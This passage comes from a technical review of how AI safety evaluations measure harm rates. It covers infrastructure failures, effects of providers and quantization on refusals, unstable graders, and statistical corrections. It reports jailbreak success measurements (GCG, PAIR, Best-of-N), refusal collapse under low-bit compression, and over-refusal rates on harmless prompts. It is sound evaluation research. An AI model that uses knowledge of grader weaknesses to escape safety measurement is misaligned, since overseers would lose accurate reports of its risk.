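It isn't always clear whether to attribute a failure to the infrastructure or the model. In seven of DeepSeek's later failures, the model used all 12,000 of its allowed tokens on hidden reasoning and never answered. If the product has the same limit, its users will see the same failure, so the results should count it as the model's behavior. Agents can also notice some faults. When the robot agent's camera service went offline, the agent correctly reported that it couldn't see, and the grader marked this as a failure. A safety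 grader could easily mistake a similar message for a refusal. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends causing such faults deliberately to see how agents respond, and reports that agents often handle them well.

Test design can prevent some of these errors. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote cases for tool-using agents in *From Evidence to Action*, and in 175 of them the right outcome is to take no action. An agent passes these cases only if it also completes the investigation that shows why it should not act, so a run that crashes at the start can't pass. The researchers report infrastructure failures separately, as reduced coverage.

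The problem is milder in tests that only collect text. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent biology research prompts to 19 models and lost only 6 of 13,395 trials to timeouts, too few to matter. Another 1.3% of responses were off-topic, cut short or empty for reasons other than safety. Counting these as refusals raises the overall refusal rate from 30.2% to 31.5%.

### The same model from another provider

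Anyone may host an open model, so evaluators often use it through one of several companies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) warns that a shared name does not prove that two providers run the same model. Providers may compress the model, add safety filters, rewrite prompts or change the default sampling settings. *DiFR* (2025) compared greedy outputs from several providers of Llama 3.1 8B with those of a local copy, using about 500,000 tokens per provider, and found that the size of the mismatch varied substantially.

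Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the choice of provider was the largest source of variation when it ran open models on a science test. Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits or returned empty or cut-off answers. One provider dropped the reasoning-effort setting, so a model performed the same at all three levels. Epoch AI scored failed requests as wrong answers. A refusal test that treated empty answers as harmless would instead give the least reliable provider a lower harm rate.

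#### Compressed weights and caches

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. Its effect on refusals is better measured than that of any other provider choice. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested 51 combinations of six small models and several number formats. In nine combinations, the quality of ordinary answers held steady but the refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of these nine were among the 11 versions compressed to 4 bits with two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ. Formats with five or more bits changed the refusal rate by less than 3 points when a grader model labeled the responses.

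The results vary too much between models to support a general correction. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found that Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of 300 unsafe requests at full precision, 13.3% in an 8-bit version, 11.0% with AWQ and 19.0% in another 4-bit version. If we treat the samples as independent, the difference between 19.0% and 14.7% has a standard error of about 3 points, so even that 4.3-point increase could be chance.

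Providers can also compress the cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, without changing the model's weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), 8-bit caches changed refusal rates on 320 harmful prompts by less than 2 percentage points. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral 7B complied with a fifth of the prompts it had originally refused, but its refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4% because it refused other prompts it had previously answered. With a 2-bit cache, Gemma 2 9B's refusal rate fell from 72.8% to 13.4%.

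#### Templates, filters and updates

A chat template is the markup that tells the model where the user's message ends and its own answer begins. Epoch AI lists outdated templates among the reasons that scores differ between providers. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) tested three models of about a billion parameters on factual knowledge and social bias, using five serving programs with greedy decoding. Switching to a program that used the same weights and engine but handled prompts differently changed scores by an average of 4.9 points on a 100-point scale for Llama 3.2 1B, and 0.2 points for Gemma 3 1B. A wrong template might well weaken refusals too, since safety training uses the correct one, but the study didn't test that.

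Content filters make it hard to tell whether the model itself refused. In RefusalBench, every refusal by the four Anthropic models on 15 clearly harmful prompts was a content filter message. Weidener and colleagues therefore attribute Anthropic's high refusal rates to the whole path between user and model. Refusals of harmless biology prompts rose from 33% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 77% for Opus 4.7, and the data can't show whether the model or the filter changed. This makes little difference to someone choosing a product, but the refusal rate can badly mislead someone who wants to know how safe the weights would be without the filter.

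A single provider can also change the model over time. According to *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), providers reserve the right to do so and announce changes, if at all, in documents they can edit at any time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart. By the second test, harmful and helpful behavior had switched places as the more common kind in long conversations.

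### Random error or a changed system

A changed system has a different expected score, which more runs only measure more precisely. The table separates such changes from random error.

| Source | Classification | Effect of more runs |
|---|---|---|
| Small early differences between agent runs | Random error | Averages out |
| Outages and rate limits | Random error if unrelated to the agent's actions | Counting them as harmless still biases the score |
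| Slow service at busy hours | Random error shared by a whole run | Averages out only over different times and days |
| Memory, time and token limits | Changed system | Doesn't remove the difference |
| Quantization, chat template, filters | Changed system | Doesn't remove the difference |
| Requests spread over several versions of a model | Random choice among different systems | Gives the average of the mixture |
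| Silent update | Changed system from an unknown date | Mixes old and new if the test spans the update |

The evidence for the busy-hours entry is weak. Anthropic noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of slower responses, but did not measure the effect.

To recognize a silent update, an evaluator needs to know how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they also repeated questions to the same version and got different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At those rates, a change in 5% of the labels over two months could be ordinary variation.

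## Whether a grader repeats its own verdict

Evaluators can measure how much a grader varies by saving a model's responses and grading them again. Some researchers who have done this call their graders stable, while others compare theirs to a coin flip. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in which responses they chose and how they counted changed verdicts.

### From response to verdict

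The evaluation software combines a rubric (the written grading instructions), the request and the response into one prompt and sends it to the grader. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) divides the grader's task into two steps. The grader first works out what a text is about and how severe it is, then applies the rubric's policy to decide whether that combination counts as unsafe. It returns its verdict as text, sometimes after some reasoning, and a short program called a parser looks for the label in that text.

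The grader has its own sampler and serving stack, so its verdict can change for the same reasons as a tested model's answer. Even at temperature 0, rounding can change which of two nearly tied labels the grader picks. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, had eleven graders, all now outdated, pick the safer of two answers at temperature 0. When they repeated the run, 0% to 5.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the grader. They suggest that such changes may be harmless, since the grader evidently rated the two answers about equally safe. A changed verdict matters more when the grader labels one response at a time, because it changes whether that response counts as harmful.

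A verdict can also go missing if the grader omits the label or formats it differently on one run, because the parser then finds nothing. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against ten-item checklists, and 30 of its outputs did not contain ten readable verdicts. The failures were concentrated, with two of the 15 questions losing all 14 of their answers. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), which used the HarmBench prompts, reports a parse-error rate of 4.6% for Sonnet, though its main conclusions held up under other ways of handling these errors. With an error rate that high, a harm rate of 5% could depend heavily on whether the software drops unreadable verdicts, counts them as harmless or asks the grader again.

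### Measures of repeatability

The same grader can seem consistent or inconsistent depending on how consistency is measured. Pairwise disagreement is the chance that two gradings of the same response differ, which is 2p(1 − p) if the grader calls the response harmful with probability p. The minority share is the fraction of gradings that differ from the most common verdict. Some studies instead count a response as unstable if its verdict changes at all over a fixed number of gradings.

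| Chance of a "harmful" verdict | Pairwise disagreement | Minority share | Any change in 20 gradings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 18% | 10% | 88% |
| 40% | 48% | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

With yes-or-no verdicts, even a grader that labels responses at random has a pairwise disagreement of only 50%.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation:

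variance between responses / (variance between responses + variance between repeated gradings)

An intraclass correlation of 1 means that the grader always repeats its scores. The correlation also depends on how much the responses differ, so a grader can get a low value just because all the responses are about equally good.

### A harness with no temperature setting

In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) tested the grading in aisev, an open-source evaluation harness from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The harness called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts changed on items near the boundary between pass and fail, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50%.

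Setting the temperature to 0 reduced verdict flips but did not eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to models of three tiers from two providers, under several sampling settings. Even with top-k at 1, which forces greedy decoding, one or two of seven borderline items received different verdicts on different runs.

The rate of one or two in seven applies to borderline responses, not to a whole evaluation, because all seven items were borderline. If 20 of 400 responses were as hard to grade as Tamba's items, the same rate would give about three to six unstable verdicts under greedy decoding. At temperature 1, if the grader were equally likely to pass or fail each of the 20, grading everything again would typically change the harm rate by about 0.8 percentage points. That is less than the ordinary standard error of 1.1 points for a 5% harm rate, but it could still move a model over a threshold.

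Tamba recommends that harnesses report the grader's disagreement with itself alongside the scores. This will matter more as evaluators move to newer graders that no longer accept a temperature setting.

### Steady averages and unsteady items

Grading looks much more stable on MTMCS-Bench, a safety test built on conversations about images. In *MTMCS-Bench*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-mini to score responses from 1 to 5 for safety awareness and helpfulness, then graded the same outputs from five models three more times. The standard deviation of a model's average score across those three gradings was between 0.003 and 0.066 points, and they concluded that the grading was stable.

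That conclusion applies to the averages, which can be steady even when individual scores are not. Suppose each score varies between gradings with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the average covers 752 conversations, one per benchmark scenario. If the variations are independent, the average will have a standard deviation of about 0.02 points. Under the same assumptions, the average would have a standard deviation of 0.066 only if individual scores had one of about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2 on this scale. A change that affected a whole grading run is a more plausible explanation for the largest figures, although three runs are too few to be sure.

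Individual verdicts can also change in opposite directions and cancel out. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's test, Llama 3 70B changed 4.2% of its verdicts, but win rates moved by only 0.2 percentage points. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical answers that GPT-4.1 graded again on another day at temperature 0, with all caches cleared. Some individual comparisons changed, but the overall conclusions did not. Even when averages vary little, they may still vary too much to rank similar models. For *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, GPT-4o mini graded 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking was about the same size.

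*The Coin Flip Judge?* looks at individual items and finds much more instability. For each of 29 general questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared the same two answers 50 times at temperature 1. The share of verdicts that disagreed with the grader's majority verdict on a question averaged 13.6%, but the medians were only 4% and 6% for the two graders, because a few very unstable questions raised the average. The average was 23.6% in the less stable half of the questions and 2.9% in the other half. If only one question in ten had been that unstable, the overall average would have been about 5%.

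The experiment also changed which answer came first from trial to trial. Some of the 13.6% may therefore come from answer order rather than repetition. Answer order could also explain why one question still had a 50% minority share at temperature 0, since a grader that always picks the first answer would produce that result.

When the graders scored each answer alone, from 1 to 10, the order could not affect the result. Even so, 44.7% of the variance in scores was within questions, and the intraclass correlations were 0.58 and 0.77. The repeated scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.6 points, but the variance between questions was also small because the study deliberately used pairs of good answers, nearly all of which scored about 9. If the answers' true scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the same grading noise would account for about 8% of the variance.

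Newer graders also change their verdicts on hard cases. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine frontier models as graders on mostly borderline items from six datasets, three of them about safety. The models ran at temperature 0 wherever the provider allowed it. Over ten identical trials, the share of verdicts that differed from the grader's first one ranged from 1.1% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 11.7% for Grok-4.1 with reasoning. Where graders scored from 1 to 5, only changes of two or more points counted.

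Grok-4.1 without reasoning changed only 3.1% of its verdicts. Rounding is more likely to alter a word before the verdict when the reasoning is long, which may explain the gap, but this comparison covers only one pair of models. GPT-5.2 changed 6.4% of its verdicts with reasoning off.

In the same study, adding 64 random characters to the system prompt, with an instruction to ignore them, raised the share of changed verdicts for Claude 4.6 Sonnet from 2.1% to 5.7%. Evaluators could use the same method to find borderline cases that greedy decoding hides. It should also stop a gateway from returning stored verdicts, as one did in Anand's experiment.

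### What averaging repeated verdicts can do

Averaging R verdicts on the same response divides the repeat-verdict component of the variance by R. In the example with 20 evenly split responses out of 400, this component is 0.0125, about a quarter of the total variance at a 5% harm rate. Averaging five verdicts per response would take 1,600 extra grader calls and lower the standard error from 1.09 to 0.97 percentage points. More repeats could not lower it below 0.94. An evaluator who mainly wants a more precise harm rate would usually do better to add prompts.

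Repeated verdicts are more useful when the label on a single response matters, for example when staff decide which failures to investigate. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time. A majority vote matched it about 90% of the time with three trials and 95% with eleven. For the less stable half of the questions, it took 15 trials to reach 90%.

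Majority voting makes more sense for repeated verdicts than for repeated responses, because the grader judges the same text each time, whereas a model's responses to the same prompt can differ in harmfulness. But voting still changes the expected score, as it does with repeated responses, so evaluators should average the verdicts when they calculate a harm rate.

Neither method can correct an error that the grader makes every time. In a pilot with 20 responses, Zhu's grader gave identical scores on two runs, which produces a reliability coefficient of 1 however accurate the grader is. Repeating one prompt measures only the noise from sampling and serving, because the wording of the instructions stays the same.

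Zhu mainly criticizes statistics from classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams. One such statistic, KR-20, measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the responses. On the 180 science answers with readable verdicts, KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.5231 for the correct verdicts, which contain no grading errors. We can therefore learn little about the grader from the low value. In simulations with the grader's error rate held at 4.72%, making the answers differ more in quality raised KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

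*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a reliability above 0.7 as acceptable and low values as a sign that a model can't do the job. Zhu objects that this reliability also depends on the spread of the responses, so the same grader could meet a fixed cut-off on one collection of responses and miss it on another.

A wide spread of responses can also hide a grader's instability. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) had a grader score 30 responses five times each at three temperatures. The responses came from the bottom, middle and top of a scale of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The average standard deviation of the repeated scores was 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the correlation between the average scores and the true levels stayed at about 0.88. It is safer to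 report the disagreement or standard deviation itself, along with how much the responses differ.

Zhu proposes measuring the effect of wording by grading the same 210 responses with three paraphrases of the instructions. In a simulation, this design detected differences between wordings even when the grader always gave the same verdict under the same wording. But three paraphrases were too few for a precise estimate. The estimated reliability coefficient averaged 0.865 across simulated studies, and the middle 90% of estimates ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

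### Changing the rubric

Real graders respond to small differences in wording. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* reports large changes in HarmBench results at temperature 0 when the grader's instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. One version called the grader a "senior AI safety evaluator" and another a "seasoned content safety specialist", and the wordings appeared to produce different levels of strictness. These results come mainly from one grader, so others may be less sensitive. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 combinations of grader and question.

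Deliberately changing a grader's rubric can have a much larger effect. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) switched four graders from a strict rubric to a lenient one, and between 32% and 70.5% of the verdicts changed. At least 99% of these changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. Ambiguous items changed more often than clear ones, by 3 to 20 percentage points. Readers therefore need to see the rubric to interpret a harm rate.

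Graders don't always follow the policy in the rubric. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 graders several definitions of safety and ran each with five seeds. Removing the standard definition barely changed the graders' accuracy, which suggests that they were relying on what they had learned in training. Two other definitions were altered. One treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, and the other treated every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe. These two should have changed over 15% of the verdicts in a multilingual prompt set, but on average only about 5% changed.

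These results are compatible with the large changes under the lenient rubric, because the number of changed verdicts depends on how many responses the new policy affects. Alloula and colleagues compared the actual changes with the expected ones, which better measures whether a grader follows instructions. When they replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral classes 1 and 2, the graders made more than twice as many changes in response to the altered definitions. An evaluator with an unusual policy could try neutral labels before switching to another grader.

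The choice of scale also affects how stable the verdicts appear. In a separate test, *Jagged Judges* compared yes-or-no verdicts with scores from 1 to 5 when a user disputed the verdict. After one counterargument, 19.4% of the yes-or-no verdicts changed, compared with 5.8% of the scores. The gap probably arises partly because the study counted a score as changed only if it moved by at least two points. If a developer counts every score of 3 or more as harmful, a move from 2 to 3 would change the harm rate, but the study would not have counted it.

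A rubric's policy is a fixed factor, because it defines what the harm rate measures. Its exact wording is closer to a random factor when several paraphrases would express the policy equally well.

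## Whether the grader is right: human adjudication and correction

A grader can consistently give a response the same wrong label. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight graders sort the same 900 responses from Gemma 3 12B into refusals, evasive answers, compliant answers and gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B, running with greedy decoding, labeled none of the responses compliant, while Claude Opus 5 labeled 179 compliant. An evaluator who relied on Llama would have reported a harm rate of zero on every rerun. Sampling three verdicts per response at temperature 1 changed the small graders' counts of compliant answers by at most three.

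To find the grader's errors, people have to read some of the responses and decide the correct labels, which researchers call adjudication. They can then compare the grader's labels with the human labels using three measures. Sensitivity is the share of harmful responses that the grader flags, the false positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful.

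Overall agreement is a poor substitute for these measures. Llama agreed with Bin Safi's reference grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 78.0% of the 900 responses. But the reference grader had labeled 71.6% of them refusals, so a program that always answered "refusal" would have agreed almost as often. Bin Safi recommends printing the count of each label, which takes no human work. A count of 180 evasive answers and no compliant ones is a good reason to read the evasive ones.

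Other studies have found large differences between graders. On responses from a second model, Bin Safi's graders gave compliance rates from 1.0% to 24.8%. Leaving out the three small graders reduced the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from about 25 to 2. *When Scanners Lie* (2026), a study of automated security scanners, reports that vulnerability scores vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the grader. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) reports the widest range. The measured success rate of one attack method, I-GCG, went from 6% to 88% when only the grading model changed. But each grading model also guided its own run of the attack, so the graders weren't labeling the same responses.

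### Why more prompts do not help

Suppose a model's true harm rate is 2%, and its grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 3%. Out of 10,000 responses, we would expect these counts:

| | Flagged as harmful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Harmless | 294 | 9,506 | 9,800 |
| Total | 474 | 9,526 | 10,000 |

The observed harm rate is 4.74%, more than twice the true rate, and the precision is only 38%. The grader wrongly flags just 3% of harmless responses, but harmless responses are so common that false positives outnumber true positives.

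As with any systematic error, adding prompts only narrows the interval around the wrong rate. With 40,000 responses, the ordinary 95% interval would run from 4.5% to 4.9%.

The same grader would understate a high harm rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that false positives and misses cancel only when the true rate equals the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive rate and the miss rate. For this grader, that is 3/(3 + 10), or 23%. The observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 23% and too low when it is above. A defense that reduces harm from 60% to 2% will look less effective than it is, because the grader understates the first figure and overstates the second.

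### The coin-flip result

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent adjudication study of safety graders, collected 6,642 human labels and found that graders performed on average only slightly better than chance. The study took 100 requests from HarmBench and used five methods, including plain requests, GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N, to get responses from four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It then compared the human labels with the verdicts of four safety graders: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier.

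The main comparison used 2,746 responses, selected so that half were harmful for each combination of model and method. The paper gives both 53% and 57% as the graders' average accuracy on such data before it removes difficult requests. On plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time. Moving the threshold between "harmful" and "harmless" did not help much, because the graders' scores hardly separated the two groups.

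These figures depend heavily on which responses people labeled. A separate grader, StrongREJECT, first screened all the outputs, and people read only those it flagged. This was reasonable, since most outputs were obvious refusals and labeling them would have used up the budget, but it also removed nearly all the easy cases. StrongREJECT itself would score exactly 50% on the balanced set, because it flagged every response in that set. Any grader that tends to make the same mistakes as StrongREJECT will also score close to 50%, however well it does on other responses.

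Suppose StrongREJECT flags one output in ten, and a grader correctly labels 55% of the flagged responses and 99% of the rest. The grader's accuracy over all outputs is then 94.6%, even though its accuracy on the flagged tenth is near chance. Neither accuracy is enough to calculate the error in a harm rate. Nobody labeled the responses that StrongREJECT passed, so the study does not measure how much harm the screening missed or how often the four graders would have flagged an ordinary refusal.

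The paper also swaps two percentages. It describes the collection as "relatively balanced", with 1,437 harmful responses (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but those counts give about 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The counts are probably correct, since the paper also says that labels became rarer toward the harmful end of the scale, and 1,437 harmful responses are enough for a balanced set of 2,746, which needs only 1,373. So nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this collection were wrong. This finding is more useful than the coin-flip headline because a reported harm rate counts flagged responses.

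### Why earlier checks looked better

Some of the same graders do well on other collections. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran the HarmBench classifier on the 596 responses that its developers had used to validate it, each labeled by three people. The classifier was right on 90.1%, with a sensitivity of 97.4% and a precision of 83.5%. For another set of responses, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports 88.3% agreement with human labels for HarmBench and 89.5% for StrongREJECT. FAR.AI, a safety research organization, used 600 human-labeled responses to validate the grader behind its security ranking of commercial models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports 89.0% agreement between that grader and the human labels.

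The absence of easy refusals can't fully explain the gap between these results and those of Schwinn and colleagues. Mu also tested graders on a set that excludes refusals, and most still had fairly high accuracy, though their precision was much lower. The best, JADES, reached 95.2% accuracy with a false positive rate of 3.9%. Screening with another grader's flags is a harsher form of selection and probably accounts for much of the remaining difference. The attack methods and the small models may also contribute, but none of these studies separates the explanations.

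General-purpose models did much worse than the dedicated classifier in Gao's test. Three small ones had precisions of 81% to 94% but sensitivities of only 6%, 17% and 65%. Like Bin Safi's small graders, these graders would make the model being tested look safer than it is. Gao did not tune their instructions, so better wording might have helped.

False positives are often refusals that go on to discuss the topic. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, people checked 500 of the grader's verdicts and found 43 false positives and 3 false negatives, a false positive rate of 14% and a sensitivity of 98%. All 43 began with a clear refusal and continued with harmless material, such as an explanation of the danger. Kadadekar's reviewer found similar errors among the label changes attributed to batching.

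Davis and colleagues designed a grading method that avoids this mistake. A language model is given only the response and infers the request it answers. The response counts as harmful only if the inferred request matches the original better than a series of decoys. On refusals that offered a safe alternative, the average error was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for StrongREJECT's rubric. But on responses that fulfilled a harmful request, the error was 0.43, because the original request was often impossible to infer. The method is therefore better suited to avoiding false alarms than to certifying that a model is safe.

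### Agreement among graders

A panel of graders corrects fewer mistakes when its members tend to make the same ones. Three graders that are each right 80% of the time would reach a correct majority verdict about 90% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% of the time if they all failed on the same responses.

Schwinn and colleagues found that their graders shared many errors. On several of the 100 requests, the four graders agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. One grader was right on 59% of responses overall, but on only 30% of those that the other three had all mislabeled. The average of the graders' scores also had no clear relationship with the human ratings.

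General judging tasks show the same weakness. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated votes by one grader. Going from one vote to five raised the accuracy of their weakest grader only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent. When graders disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so disagreements can help an evaluator choose responses for people to read. Responses on which the graders agree also need some human checking.

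Schwinn and colleagues also propose keeping only the requests that graders handle well. With the best 41 of the 100, average accuracy rose to 70%. But a harm rate on those 41 covers a narrower set of requests, chosen because they are easy to grade rather than because they are important. If a model's worst failures are hard to recognize, such a benchmark will leave them out.

### Correcting the harm rate

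The counts in the table follow from one equation:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving it for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates for imperfect tests:

true rate = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

In the example, this gives (4.74 − 3)/(90 − 3), or 2%. Lee and colleagues apply the formula to model graders and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

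Gao and Schwinn and colleagues use a simpler correction, multiplying the observed rate by the precision, which here gives 4.74% × 0.38 = 1.8%. This is slightly too low because the correction removes the 294 false alarms but does not add back the 20 harmful responses that the grader missed. It therefore works well for a grader that misses few harmful responses, like the HarmBench classifier, and badly for one with a sensitivity of 6%.

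Precision also depends on how common harmful responses are, so it doesn't carry over from one test to another. About 45% of Gao's validation responses were harmful, and the classifier's precision of 83.5% corresponds to a false positive rate of about 16%. If both error rates stayed the same on a test where only 2% of responses were harmful, precision would fall to about 11%. The false positive rate would probably be lower on a test full of plain refusals, but an evaluator has to measure the rate there.

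### What the correction costs

The error rates are also estimates. If the 3% false positive rate comes from 300 human-adjudicated harmless responses, its standard error is 0.98 percentage points. The formula multiplies this by (1 − true rate)/(sensitivity − false positive rate), or 0.98/0.87, which contributes about 1.1 points to the standard error of the corrected harm rate. The 95% interval around 2% would then extend below zero even if the grader had labeled a million responses. Halving this contribution would take 1,200 adjudicated harmless responses.

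Sensitivity matters much less at such a low harm rate. Estimating it from 100 harmful responses adds less than 0.1 points. An evaluator with a fixed number of human labels should therefore use most of them on harmless responses when harm is rare. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels, based on a small pilot.

With very few labels, the correction can produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which tests whether recommended items exist in a catalog, applied the Rogan-Gladen formula to film recommendations. Because one of the two error rates was estimated from only three labels, three of the four corrected rates were negative. A safety test would also produce a negative corrected rate if the observed harm rate were 2% and the estimated false positive rate were 3%.

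At low harm rates, ignoring the grader and using the human labels directly can be more precise. Lee and colleagues find that, for a grader that correctly classifies about 95% of both harmful and harmless responses, human labels alone give the smaller variance when the true harm rate is below about 6% or above about 94%. Many safety scores fall in those ranges.

Prediction-powered inference, a family of methods from 2023, combines the two sources. It starts from the harm rate that people found in a labeled sample, then adjusts it with the grader's verdicts:

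corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all responses − grader's rate in the sample)

The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that a useless grader gets a λ near zero, which leaves the human estimate almost unchanged. In our example, the best λ is about 0.38. The next table compares the methods for 400 randomly chosen human labels, assuming the grader labels so many other responses that their sampling error is negligible.

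| Method | Standard error at a 2% harm rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.7 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.0 points |
| PPI++ | 0.6 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also found PPI++ more efficient than Rogan-Gladen. But PPI++ needs a labeled sample representative of the test responses. Suppose an evaluator reuses labels from an older model with a 10% harm rate to correct the score of a new model with a 2% rate. If the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate have not changed, Rogan-Gladen still gives 2%. Multiplying the flagged rate by the old precision gives 3.6%, and prediction-powered inference with λ at 1 gives 3.0%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason.

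Choosing which responses people read can help more than choosing a formula. In the example with 10,000 responses, people could read all 474 flagged responses and a random 1,000 of the others. Reading the flagged responses removes the false alarms without an estimate of the false positive rate, and reading the 1,000 unflagged ones provides an estimate of the misses. The standard error is about 0.2 points, compared with 0.4 if people read 1,474 responses chosen at random. Reading only the flagged responses, as in the coin-flip study, would leave the misses unknown.

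### When error rates differ between models

A grader's errors depend partly on how a model writes. Suppose 2% of model A's responses and 4% of model B's are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of the harmful responses from each. Model A tends to explain its refusals at length, so the grader wrongly flags 5% of its harmless responses. Model B refuses in one sentence, and the grader wrongly flags only 1%. The measured harm rates are 6.7% for A and 4.6% for B, so the safer model looks worse.

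Correcting both rates with an average false positive rate of 3% widens the gap, to 4.3% for A and 1.8% for B. The evaluator can recover the correct rates only by measuring the false positive rate for each model separately. With 300 adjudicated harmless responses per model, however, the difference in false positive rates would have a standard error of about 1.6 points, which is too large to establish a 2-point gap.

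Fiedler found a reversal like this in real data, on biology questions. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan-Gladen correction with shared error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. Mistral Large barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the formula magnifies any mismatch in error rates when sensitivity and the false positive rate are close. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval more than 100 points wide. PPI++ got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

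On mathematics questions, the grader's error rates for the two models looked similar enough that the data did not rule out using the same correction for both. The shared correction still produced a significant difference of 8.9 points when the true difference was 0.3. Fiedler therefore treats similar error rates as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

Safety graders' errors vary in the same way as those in Fiedler's tests, which did not involve safety. Schwinn and colleagues found that grader accuracy changed with the combination of model and attack method. FAR.AI's grader missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity, so its raw scores would understate risk more in biology than in cybersecurity.

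### One harmful response out of many

False positives accumulate when an evaluator counts a prompt as a failure if any of its responses is flagged. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response, and the grader has an independent 3% chance of wrongly flagging each one. The evaluator will record a failure on about 26% of prompts after ten responses per prompt and 95% after a hundred. If the same wording triggers the grader each time, the errors will be concentrated in fewer prompts, but the reported rate will still rise with the number of responses.

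This scoring rule helps explain why a ranking in the coin-flip study reversed. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack method, but it came last after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each method's success rate by the grader's precision. They had allowed Best-of-N up to 10,000 responses per prompt. Over 10,000 responses, even a grader with a false positive rate of one in 10,000 would have a 63% chance of flagging a harmless model at least once on each prompt.

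The correction is reasonable if the search stops at the first flagged response, because the chance that this response is harmful is the precision. It can overcorrect if the evaluator collects several. With a precision of 22%, five flagged responses to one prompt would include at least one harmful response 71% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, so the true figure should lie between 22% and 71%. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses per prompt for this reason. Having people read the responses would settle whether any are harmful more directly than applying the correction.

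### How far to trust human labels

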